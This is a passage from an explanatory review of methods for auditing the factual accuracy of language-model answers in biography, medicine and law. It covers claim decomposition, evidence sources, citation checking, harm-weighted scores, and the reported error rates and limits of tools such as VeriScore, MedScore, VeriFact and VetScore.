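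Blind spots are a bigger problem because an audit can also reject true claims. Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore does this. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims from answers by six models, without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Where the two researchers agreed on a label, VeriScore matched it 84 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). These were presumably the easier claims, since the researchers agreed only 78 percent of the time.

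Where the two people agreed, 97 percent of the claims VeriScore accepted had support, but so did 35 percent of the claims it rejected. Precision on this audit is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and it can fall if training leads a model to write more of the kind of claim that VeriScore wrongly rejects.

Amatya and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the evidence source. They checked biography claims against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and from 35 to 14 percent for the untrained model. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

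A gap in the evidence can distort a before-and-after comparison if it lowers one score more than the other, as it did here. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where the difference was statistically significant for one of them. An auditor who used only one source could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether training had helped.

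More detailed answers are especially likely to include claims that the evidence source does not cover. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims before training, 18 of them true, and the source covers them all. Precision, the share of claims the source supports, is 90 percent. After training, the answer contains the same 20 claims and 10 new ones about specialised points. All 10 are true, but the source covers only 4. Precision falls to 22 out of 30, or 73 percent, while the share of true claims rises to 28 out of 30, or 93 percent. The audit therefore scores the new answer lower, even though the judge was right to prefer it.

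Even a source that covers every claim may be wrong or out of date, so it can contradict a true claim or support a false one. If a model has learned an updated dose from this year's guideline and the evidence source holds last year's, the audit will count the improvement as an error.

An auditor can test most of these possibilities. The fall in precision is much more likely to reflect a loss of accuracy if it comes from claims the source contradicts than if it comes from claims the source doesn't cover. Repeating the audit with a second source shows whether the result depends on what the first one covers. A person can read a sample of the unsupported claims from before and after training to see how many are false. If these checks still show a fall, it is reasonable to conclude that the judge rewarded something other than accuracy.

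### When precision stays the same

An unchanged score is even harder to interpret, because different changes can cancel out. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, of which the source supports 15 and contradicts 5. If training replaces the 5 false claims with 5 true ones that the source doesn't cover, precision stays at 75 percent even though every claim is now true. The reverse can also happen, with false claims replacing true ones that the source doesn't cover. Amatya and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of improvement on such measures doesn't rule out a gain in factuality.

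Random variation can also hide a change. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In a separate test, they used SAFE to score one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@K differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to +5. A test of that size could easily miss a real loss of two points.

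F1@K also changes with the choice of K. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from the untrained model using values of K taken from different groups of models. The model's F1@K was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Adding one more training run to a group raised K from 20 to 23, which was enough to make one trained model's small gain statistically insignificant. An auditor who reports F1@K should therefore fix K before comparing models and also report precision.

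## Auditing medical text against literature, citations and patient records

Different medical claims need different kinds of evidence. An auditor can use literature and guidelines to determine whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, but needs a patient's record to determine whether she stopped taking warfarin in March. If a chatbot cites a web page for either claim, the auditor can also check whether the page supports it.

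### General medical knowledge

Medical answers are harder to split than biographies because they contain conditions, speak directly to the reader and mix facts with advice. Suppose a chatbot writes:

> If your kidneys are healthy, ibuprofen is fine for a few days, but take it with food. It can irritate the stomach.

Decomposition can produce five kinds of invalid claim from this reply:

| Fault | Claim in the list | Problem |
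|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Ibuprofen is fine for a few days. | The condition about the kidneys is missing. |
| Context-dependent | It can irritate the stomach. | Nothing shows what "it" is. |
| Redundant | Ibuprofen may cause stomach irritation. | The list already has "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." |
| Hallucinated | Ibuprofen can cause kidney stones. | The reply doesn't mention kidney stones. |
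| Non-declarative | Take ibuprofen with food. | An instruction is neither true nor false. |

These faults distort precision in different directions. The incomplete claim could count as an error even though the chatbot's sentence was correct. The hallucinated claim counts against the chatbot, although the decomposing model made the mistake. Repeating a true claim raises the score without adding information.

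*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) adapts decomposition to medical answers. It keeps a condition inside the claim it governs, so the first row would become "Ibuprofen is fine for a few days for people with healthy kidneys." It then checks the claims against medical text. The test data include AskDocsAI, a set of medical questions from Reddit, and PUMA, which contains answers that people wrote on Yahoo! Answers.

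MedScore extracted up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods, with fewer hallucinations and vague references. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), who describe a similar audit for veterinary answers in *VetScore*, write that FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or hallucinated claims, while VeriScore often left claims out. When an audit leaves claims out, an answer can score high on precision even though very little of it was checked.

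Huang and colleagues also found that MedScore varied substantially with the decomposition method, the collection of medical texts and the language model. A score of 80 percent therefore means little unless the auditor reports all three.

Choosing which texts to check against is especially hard when guidelines disagree. American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, and European ones as 140/90 or above. The American guidelines therefore support the claim "A clinic reading of 132/82 is high blood pressure", and the European ones contradict it. An auditor who uses both needs a rule for such conflicts, or has to add the missing context ("under American guidelines") to the claim before checking it.

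*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that keeps guidelines separate from the language model, so that hospitals can replace an outdated version immediately or use special protocols for some patients. Medical experts choose the guidelines because the model was poor at suggesting them. Keeping the guidelines separate would also let an auditor use the same dated set before and after training.

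### Cited sources

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automated audit of the web pages that chatbots cite. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's patient site, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum. Five models answered each question and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every page cited in the same answer.

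A statement passed if at least one of those pages supported it. This rule is generous, because a statement passes even if its own footnote points to the wrong page. The results in the 2024 preprint were still poor:

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
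| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Only the first model, GPT-4 with web search, could look up sources. The others had to produce web addresses from memory. GPT-4 still gave no sources in more than a fifth of its answers, which accounts for part of its shortfall. Its sources fully supported nearly 80 percent of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30 percent of its answers to the Reddit questions, which were more open-ended.

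All five models are now obsolete, but newer ones still produce faulty citations. Kartáč and colleagues had six of them answer veterinary questions and quote a passage from a supplied article for each claim. The share of valid quotations ranged from 93 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42 percent for Mistral Small 4.

To test SourceCheckup's claim checker, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88 percent of the time, while the doctors agreed with each other 85 percent of the time on average. This comparison favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict removes some individual mistakes. The doctors matched the majority 90 to 95 percent of the time, although their own votes helped to form it. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85 percent of the time, so it did roughly as well as another doctor would have.

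Doctors reviewed 110 pairs from GPT-4 with web search that the claim checker had rejected, and confirmed 105 of the rejections. Checking a claim against a specific page is easier than deciding whether the claim is true. Wu and colleagues chose the easier task partly because medical experts can disagree about what is true. They note that a model could get a perfect score by copying its sources word for word.

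Medical training doesn't necessarily make a claim checker better at this work. In the veterinary study, scores from Google's MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, correlated at 0.45 with experts' verdicts on whether the quoted passages supported each claim. Scores from the general-purpose Gemini 3.6 Flash correlated at 0.80. MedGemma was built on an older model, which may explain part of the gap.

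A page that supports a claim may still be the wrong source for the reader. For example, a page about adult doses can fully support a dose that would be dangerous for a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source suits the reader as a separate question, which depends on factors such as how current the source is and which population it covers.

### The patient's record

Checking a discharge summary means searching a record that may contain hundreds of notes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates this for the part of the summary that describes the patient's hospital stay. It splits both the summary and the patient's earlier notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the notes. It then labels the summary statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported)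 or "not addressed".

The researchers used 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each patient had two summaries, the original by a clinician and a new one by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The same Llama model also split the summaries into claims and checked them, so any independence in the checking had to come from the patient record and the narrower question.

In one case, Llama wrote that doctors intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact rejected the claim because nurses' notes showed that he had been intubated for a procedure. The patient was in shock, so only the stated reason for intubation was wrong. A reader could easily miss such an error without checking the notes.

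Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, which included atomic claims and whole sentences. Three clinicians labelled each one. On atomic claims from Llama's summaries, VeriFact matched the final human labels 88.8 percent of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 88.5 percent of the time. On whole sentences, the figures were 92.7 and 84.7 percent.

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But they compared the system with a consensus and the clinicians with one another, which favours the system, as in the SourceCheckup study. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker detects errors when most claims are supported. In the septic shock case, 27 of the 30 claims got the label "supported", so a checker that accepted everything would have matched VeriFact on 90 percent of them.

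Clinicians had much more trouble agreeing on errors. Among atomic claims from Llama's summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was only 34 percent, barely better than chance. Part of this drop comes from how the claims were selected, since those that someone objected to include the disputed ones. Still, a false-claim count depends on these labels, so a small change in the count after training could reflect who labelled the claims.

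The clinicians' own summaries were harder to check. The clinicians had spoken to patients and read notes from other wards, but the database held mainly intensive-care notes and some test reports, so many of their claims had no support in the available record. VeriFact tended to mark such claims "not supported" when the human labellers chose "not addressed". After the researchers merged the two labels, agreement on atomic claims was 79.2 percent.

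The search can also miss evidence. VeriFact's agreement with the human labels rose as it retrieved more statements, and it was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Some of the claims it found no support for may have had support in statements ranked too low to be retrieved. The record itself can be wrong. Clinicians copy outdated information from one note to the next, and the search can still retrieve an old note after somebody has corrected the mistake in a newer one.

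Newer models seem to invent little when they are given the patient's record, but they leave a lot out. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about patients at Stanford, using reference answers validated by physicians. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included 78 percent of the facts in those answers.

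That model's precision, the share of facts in its answers that also appeared in the reference answers, was only 43 percent. When the researchers compared answers to 50 of the questions, from a mix of models, with the full record, 99.2 percent of the facts were faithful to it. Most of the extra material was accurate but hadn't been asked for. The answers' main weakness was omissions, which precision doesn't measure.

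### Advice and instructions

Clinical notes contain many instructions, such as "repeat scan in four weeks". When Chung and colleagues split the clinicians' summaries into whole sentences, 19.8 percent of those sentences were invalid. Most of these were vague or incomplete, but some were instructions or questions. Having a language model rewrite the text as atomic claims cut the invalid share to 0.4 percent.

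An auditor can check an instruction by rewriting it as a claim, but has to choose what the claim should assert. "Repeat scan in four weeks" could become "The team plans to repeat the scan in four weeks" or "Patients with this condition should have a repeat scan after four weeks." The auditor can check the first version against the patient's record and the second against a guideline. If the team had planned the wrong interval, the record would support the first claim but the guideline would contradict the second, so an audit that used only the record would miss the error.

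Checking advice for one patient often requires both the medical literature and the patient's record. Whether "You can safely take ibuprofen" is true depends on the patient's kidneys, her other medicines and what the literature reports about people like her. A claim checker with only the literature may reject the advice because ibuprofen is unsafe for many people, and one with only the record has no basis for calling it safe. The auditor can split the sentence into a claim about the patient and a claim about the drug, but must also check that the claim about the drug applies to this patient.

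### Weighting claims by harm

MedScore, SourceCheckup and VeriFact, like FActScore, don't weight claims by danger. Kartáč and colleagues do weight them in VetScore. A language model rates how much harm each claim could cause if it were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). A separate step decides whether the passages quoted in the answer support the claim. If claim i has the harm rating hᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 when the passages support it and 0 when they don't, the score is

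S = 1 − Σ hᵢ^2.426 (1 − vᵢ) / Σ hᵢ^2.426

The exponent turns the five ratings into weights of about 1, 5, 14, 29 and 50. A level 5 claim therefore weighs about as much as four claims combined, one from each lower level.

The warfarin reply discussed earlier shows the effect of weighting. Six of its eight claims had support, and the two errors concerned how long warfarin lasts and whether paracetamol affects the INR. Suppose the claims about bleeding and the maximum dose of paracetamol are rated 5, both errors and the claim that paracetamol is safer 4, the two general claims about warfarin 2, and the claim about ibuprofen's drug class 1. The weighted score is then 71 percent. If the reply had been right about the INR but had called ibuprofen an antibiotic, the score would be 85 percent. Ordinary precision is 75 percent in both cases.

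Kartáč and colleagues tested VetScore on 4,068 claims, each labelled by three veterinary experts or students. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, its weighted scores correlated at 0.80 with scores calculated from the human labels. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.81, when the automated score left out the harm ratings. The ratings helped only when the researchers added up the weights of the unsupported claims without dividing by the total, which raised the correlation from 0.68 to 0.75. Harm ratings may therefore be more useful in a score that totals errors than in one that measures their share.

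The researchers also had models give a passage one harm-adjusted score without splitting it into claims, much as a holistic judge would. These scores correlated with the human scores at 0.29 to 0.49, compared with 0.68 to 0.80 for the same four models using VetScore. This favours claim-level checking, but the test was somewhat biased against single scores because the human scores came from claim labels and the same formula VetScore uses, and no expert had rated a whole passage.

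People agreed less about harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about support (0.62). VetScore also ignores omissions, and nobody has yet validated it for human medicine.

In human medicine, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) comes close to a harm-weighted audit. It splits clinical decisions into diagnoses, tests, treatments and factual claims, and rates each for validity and for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 3. Each decision gets the harm rating of its most dangerous part, including any important omission. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) also uses the highest rating, though its language-model judge works from a rubric. On its scale, "stop your insulin" rates 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse rates 1. It doesn't add ratings because they only rank harms by severity, so two harms at level 2 don't equal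 one at level 4.

Taking the maximum prevents many harmless claims from hiding a dangerous one, but an answer with five dangerous errors then scores the same as an answer with one. A weighted sum separates those answers, but someone has to choose the weights. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which scores recommended actions against expert rubrics, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Its researchers chose this ratio because it kept the ranking of models stable, which doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

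An auditor can avoid choosing weights by reporting the number of false claims at each level of harm, although the levels still depend on judgment. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two language models graded 613 facts from clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and their grades differed for 15 percent of the facts.

Audits can also weight a claim checker's own mistakes by the harm they could cause. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) scores systems that check whether evidence supports a proposed cancer therapy. Accepting an unsupported therapy carries the heaviest weight, 30 percent of the total, because a patient might then receive it. By that standard, a checker that wrongly rejects some sound claims is safer than one that accepts dangerous claims, even if the first makes more mistakes overall.

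## Auditing legal text against statutes, judgments and citations

Lawyers normally cite a statute or a judgment for each statement of law, so an auditor of legal text often knows which document to open. The auditor also has to check whether that document has legal authority. A judgment can match a memo's claim exactly and still have none, because a higher court has since overruled it or because it comes from another country.

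### Five questions about a citation

Suppose a woman loses a federal lawsuit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. The chatbot says 30 days and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which requires a notice of appeal "within 30 days after entry of the judgment". An auditor has to ask five questions about this citation:

| Question | What the auditor consults | Answer here |
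|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | A database of rules, statutes or judgments | Yes |
| Is the quotation correct? | The text of the rule | Yes |
| Does the authority support the proposition? | The rule, its exceptions and the facts of the case | No |
| Is it still good law? | Later amendments and judgments | Yes |
| Does it bind in this jurisdiction? | The reach of the rule and the rank of the court | Yes |

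The third answer is no because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. On day 40, a reader who believed the chatbot might give up an appeal that was still open. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this deadline as their main example in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. A claim checker needs the opponent's identity to catch the error. If decomposition produces only "The deadline for an appeal is 30 days", the checker will probably accept it.

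Other citations fail only the fourth question. A memo might claim that federal courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, citing the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* judgment. The judgment supports the claim, which was correct for forty years, but the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. A checker that compares the memo only with the judgment will miss this. The fifth question matters when a memo relies on a court in another jurisdiction or on a dissenting judge, whose opinion may be persuasive but is not binding.

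Taranukhin and Shwartz want auditors to record the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case with every claim, since the right label can change with any of them. They tried their labels on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, which shows how the labels work but not how often real systems fail.

### Looking up cases and quotations

Whether a cited case exists is the easiest thing to check, provided the database is complete. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from old appellate briefs and asked five models to find them. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US judgments. All but the smallest found more than 80 percent of the invented cases and mismatched case names.

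The models also flagged many genuine citations. A lookup in CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 66 percent of these false, and OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 25 percent false. Across all types of error, GPT-5 found 84 percent of the planted mistakes, but only 41 percent of its warnings were right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in a different search program, found only 63 percent of the mistakes, but 76 percent of its warnings were right.

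These false alarms can distort a comparison of a model before and after training. Liu and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT tend to cite less famous cases than the earliest versions did. If training has a similar effect, more of the model's genuine citations will be missing from a free database, and the audit will wrongly count them as invented. CourtListener also does not record whether a judgment is still good law, so an auditor needs another source for that, often a paid one.

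An auditor who has the full text can easily check a quotation by running an ordinary text search for the exact words. Language models are less dependable at this. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered some real citations from US court opinions and briefs, then had models read each passage with the cited text and decide whether the citation was sound. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations replaced with an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

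A wrong page is a smaller fault than a wrong case, since another page of the same judgment may support the claim. But the models' explanations show that they often hadn't checked the page. GPT-5, for example, accepted a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos as the source of a rule about reading statements in context. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 percent of the time, so a text search would have caught most of these errors.

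With stricter instructions, the models caught more wrong pages but also rejected more sound citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78 percent of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59 percent, but rejected 36 percent of sound citations, up from 12 percent.

### Whether the authority supports the claim

A citation can fail to support a claim in ways other than giving the wrong page. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven of these in *When Citations Mislead?*. They used explanatory parentheticals, the short notes lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided, such as "(holding that the threat was a bail-qualifying offense)".

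Demir and Canbaz collected more than 700 parentheticals from briefs filed in New York's highest court and kept 180 that required some legal inference. A language model used these as examples of style to write 849 supported claims about 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025. It then altered those claims to produce others that the decisions refute or don't address. The full set has 3,396 claims, of which about a quarter are supported, half refuted and a quarter not found.

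Seven models read the full decisions and labelled the claims, with an overall accuracy of 81 to 97 percent. The type of alteration made a large difference:

| Alteration | Correct label | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed condition ("if" becomes "regardless of") | Refuted | 97% | 93–100% |
| Reversed outcome | Refuted | 96% | 91–99% |
| Wrong person or statute from the same decision | Refuted | 91% | 80–98% |
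| Majority's view attributed to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% | 77–98% |
| Plausible detail that the decision doesn't give | Not found | 81% | 45–97% |
| Argument that the court never discussed | Not found | 80% | 66–93% |
| Precedent that the decision doesn't cite | Not found | 72% | 24–95% |

The models detected contradictions better than missing support. On average, they accepted as supported 4 percent of the refuted claims and 15 percent of the claims whose support was missing. An audit that relies on such a model will tend to overstate the precision of legal text, whereas VeriScore, with web evidence, tended to understate it by rejecting claims that had support.

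The high scores warrant some caution. Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the labels, which come from the instructions for writing each claim. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, had also extracted the parentheticals from the briefs and seems to have written the claims, which may have given it an advantage.

Some of the models' errors are also debatable. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, and a claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The section covers that offence, but the decision doesn't say so, and the correct label was "not found". At least six of the seven models got the label wrong. An auditor who added the statute to the evidence would mark the claim as supported.

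Models find it even harder to notice missing support when they have to choose an authority instead of checking one. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings the court had attributed to the case it cited. In 1,670 items, he replaced the right holding with a similar one, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of these items. Most were inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

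### Checking claims during drafting

An audit can also run while a system is producing an answer. In *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model writes an answer from eight retrieved passages and marks which passage each claim relies on. A second copy receives the answer and the passages but not the first copy's reasoning. It splits the answer into claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited.

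Qian and colleagues tested GANDR on 185 legal questions. They counted an answer as correct if a model judge approved its conclusion and every citation led to a passage the search had returned. GANDR scored 70.8 percent, 11.3 points above the best of five other systems built on the same model. With three other models, it led that system by 3.2 to 6.5 points.

The audit itself didn't produce this gain. GANDR releases an answer as soon as a simple program approves its format, whatever the claim checker has found. It did so in the first round in 98.6 percent of runs, and no rewrite led to a passing answer. Qian and colleagues credit the gain to the drafting instructions and the release rule. When they instead made release depend on the claim checker approving 95 percent of the claims, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, because nearly every answer went through rewrites that made it worse.

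The audit's labels may still help a reader decide what to check. Two people with legal training labelled 148 claims and agreed on 131. The claim checker flagged 88 percent of the claims they found fault with, and 80 percent of its flags were right, which gives an F1 score of 0.84. It chose the same label as the annotators, out of four options, only 46 percent of the time.

These figures imply that the annotators found fault with 11 of the 35 claims the checker had passed. The sample had equal numbers of claims under each of the checker's labels, so only a quarter of the claims had passed. In an answer where most claims pass, the audit would probably miss a larger share of the faults than it did in this test.

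Each test question also came with the legal text needed to answer it, so Qian and colleagues say they have validated GANDR only for questions where the legal authority is supplied, not for open legal research. The system does not check whether a supplied passage is still good law.

### Answers about Canadian case law

*CanLegalRAGBench*, by Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), comes closer to ordinary legal research. A language model wrote its 532 questions from Canadian judgments, and law students and a paralegal answered them. Three systems searched a collection of about 1,100 legal documents and wrote answers to the same questions. Using a version of FActScore, Gemini 2.5 Pro split the systems' answers into atomic claims and checked each claim against the documents that the system had retrieved and, separately, against the human answer.

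The retrieved documents supported 71 to 77 percent of the systems' claims, while the human answers supported only 42 to 49 percent. Many questions have several relevant judgments, and two sound answers can rely on different ones. When the systems received the judgments that the human answers relied on, agreement with those answers rose to between 58 and 63 percent. Most of the claims that still didn't match may not be false. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 unmatched claims from one system and found that 20 were irrelevant or too detailed and only 2 were hallucinations.

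The researchers also examined claims that the legal documents didn't support, 25 from each of two systems. Real errors made up 58 percent of one sample and 40 percent of the other. Many of the remaining claims were summaries or linking statements that combined several documents. The researchers estimate that between 8 and 29 percent of all claims were hallucinated. The upper figure counts every unsupported claim from the worst system as an error. Multiplying each system's share of unsupported claims by the share of real errors in its sample gives hallucination rates of about 12 and 9 percent, although samples of 25 are too small for much precision.

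Some of the errors were specific to law. One answer presented a minority opinion from the Supreme Court of Canada as binding law, and another attributed a British Columbia judgment to the courts of Yukon, where the user lived. But Zhao and colleagues largely ignored the age of judgments and the rank of courts in their evaluation, so an overruled judgment could count as support.

### Error rates up to 2026

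Early studies of legal errors focused on invented cases. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues reported that chatbots' hallucination rates on questions about federal court cases ranged from 58 percent (GPT-4) to 88 percent (Llama 2), according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

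Companies that sell legal databases then offered tools that search real documents before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), the LexisNexis tool answered 65 percent of questions correctly and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool 42 percent. Westlaw's tool hallucinated more often partly because its answers were longer.

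Both companies have since released newer tools, so these figures are out of date, but errors still reach the courts. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*.

There is no single error rate for 2026, because studies measure different tasks and each tests particular tools at one point in time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) also points out this problem. To measure invented citations, Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent of citations from early versions named a non-existent case or the wrong case, compared with 1.2 percent from a 2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.6 percent from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. At 6.6 percent, a document with 20 citations has a 74 percent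 chance of containing at least one such error, if errors are independent. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and the count excludes real cases that don't support the claim.

Hallucination rates also vary with the type of authority cited. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9 percent of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8 percent of their references to laws.

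Results look better in tests that score whole answers and compare them with lawyers' work. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study from October 2025 put 200 US research questions to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another and did at least as well as the lawyers. Alexi, one of the vendors, reports 80 percent accuracy for its own product and 71 percent for the lawyers. An audit that finds errors in a model's legal answers therefore doesn't show that a lawyer would have made fewer.

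Court records show what kinds of mistakes reach the courts, but not how common they are. By October 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year, as Demir reports. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. The true share may be higher, since a judge or opponent can catch an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

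### Contested law

Some legal claims have no settled label because the law is unsettled. US federal appeals courts sometimes read the same statute differently, and each court's reading binds only the courts below it. The claim "The statute covers part-time workers" could be right in a federal court in Texas, wrong in one in California and undecided in a region whose appeals court hasn't ruled. Finding more sources won't give the claim a single label until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question.

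Taranukhin and Shwartz propose labelling a claim "unsettled" when valid authorities conflict on it or no binding authority answers it. They would credit an answer that reports the disagreement and penalise one that presents a disputed view as settled. An auditor can do this by checking how the answer words the claim. For example, "Appeals courts disagree about whether the statute covers part-time workers" is a factual claim that the conflicting judgments support.

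How the auditor counts claims about unsettled questions can change the score considerably. Take an answer with 20 claims, of which 14 are supported, 2 are contradicted and 4 state one side of an unsettled question as law. Precision is 70 percent if the auditor counts those four as unsupported, and 88 percent if the auditor leaves them out. If training taught the model to present three of the four as disputed, the answer would be more accurate, and precision would rise to 85 percent under the first rule but only to 89 percent under the second.

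Lawyers can also disagree about what a single judgment decided. If a court excuses a tenant from paying rent after a flood, the judgment might cover only floods, or any disaster that makes a home unusable. A claim based on the broader reading may be a reasonable argument, but it isn't yet established law. Experts can disagree even on the simpler question of whether a cited page supports a claim. Three legal analysts in Verma's study each labelled the same 20 citations, and all three agreed on nine of the ten from court opinions and eight of the ten from briefs. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that auditors publish such disagreements instead of forcing a consensus.

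## How claim lists distort the text they come from

An audit scores a list of claims taken from a text, so any difference between the list and the text can cause an error in the score. For example, the list may leave out conditions or include invented claims. MedScore is designed to avoid these faults in medical answers, but they occur with any kind of text.

### Three tests of a claim list

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, judge a claim list on entailment, coverage and decontextualisation. A list passes on entailment if every claim in it is true whenever the text is true. It passes on coverage if it captures everything in the text that evidence could confirm or refute, and leaves out the rest. From the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good list includes both numbers and omits "iconic".

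Decontextualisation, the requirement that each claim keep its meaning when read alone, is harder to judge by eye. Suppose a text reports that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if a search finds that he opposes health care regulation, the claim checker will reject the claim even though its source sentence was correct. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test how missing context affects the verdict. A language model adds all the missing context it can find to a claim, and a search gathers evidence on both versions. The original claim fails the test if the missing context would have changed the verdict, or if the evidence behind the verdict concerns something else.

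The Claimify paper compared its own method with three others for extracting claims from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o for every extraction. One of the others, DnD, splits a sentence and adds context in a single step.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99% | 88% | 89% | 81% |
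| VeriScore | 99% | 56% | 97% | 78% |
| SAFE | 97% | 87% | 26% | 78% |
| DnD | 89% | 92% | 20% | 78% |

VeriScore's claims were faithful to the text, but they left out 44 percent of the checkable details. SAFE and DnD captured far more but also turned most of the opinions and other uncheckable material into claims. With all four methods, about a fifth of the claims lacked important context. Adding the context reversed the verdict in 11 to 13 percent of cases.

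GPT-4o also did most of the grading, although the researchers' labels agreed with it on 75 of 80 entailment decisions. Claimify's claims are faithful to the source partly because it skips sentences it can't interpret. For example, if a sentence credits AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies, and the text doesn't show whether each company had advances in both, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

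Claim lists distort plainer text less. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers, including biographies. Only one claim misstated its source, and 13 others needed outside context.

### The dispute over atomicity

Some researchers add a fourth test, atomicity, which requires each claim to make only one assertion. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it out because splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim for each state, but an auditor could then extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson also cite earlier studies in which finer claims didn't consistently lead to better verdicts.

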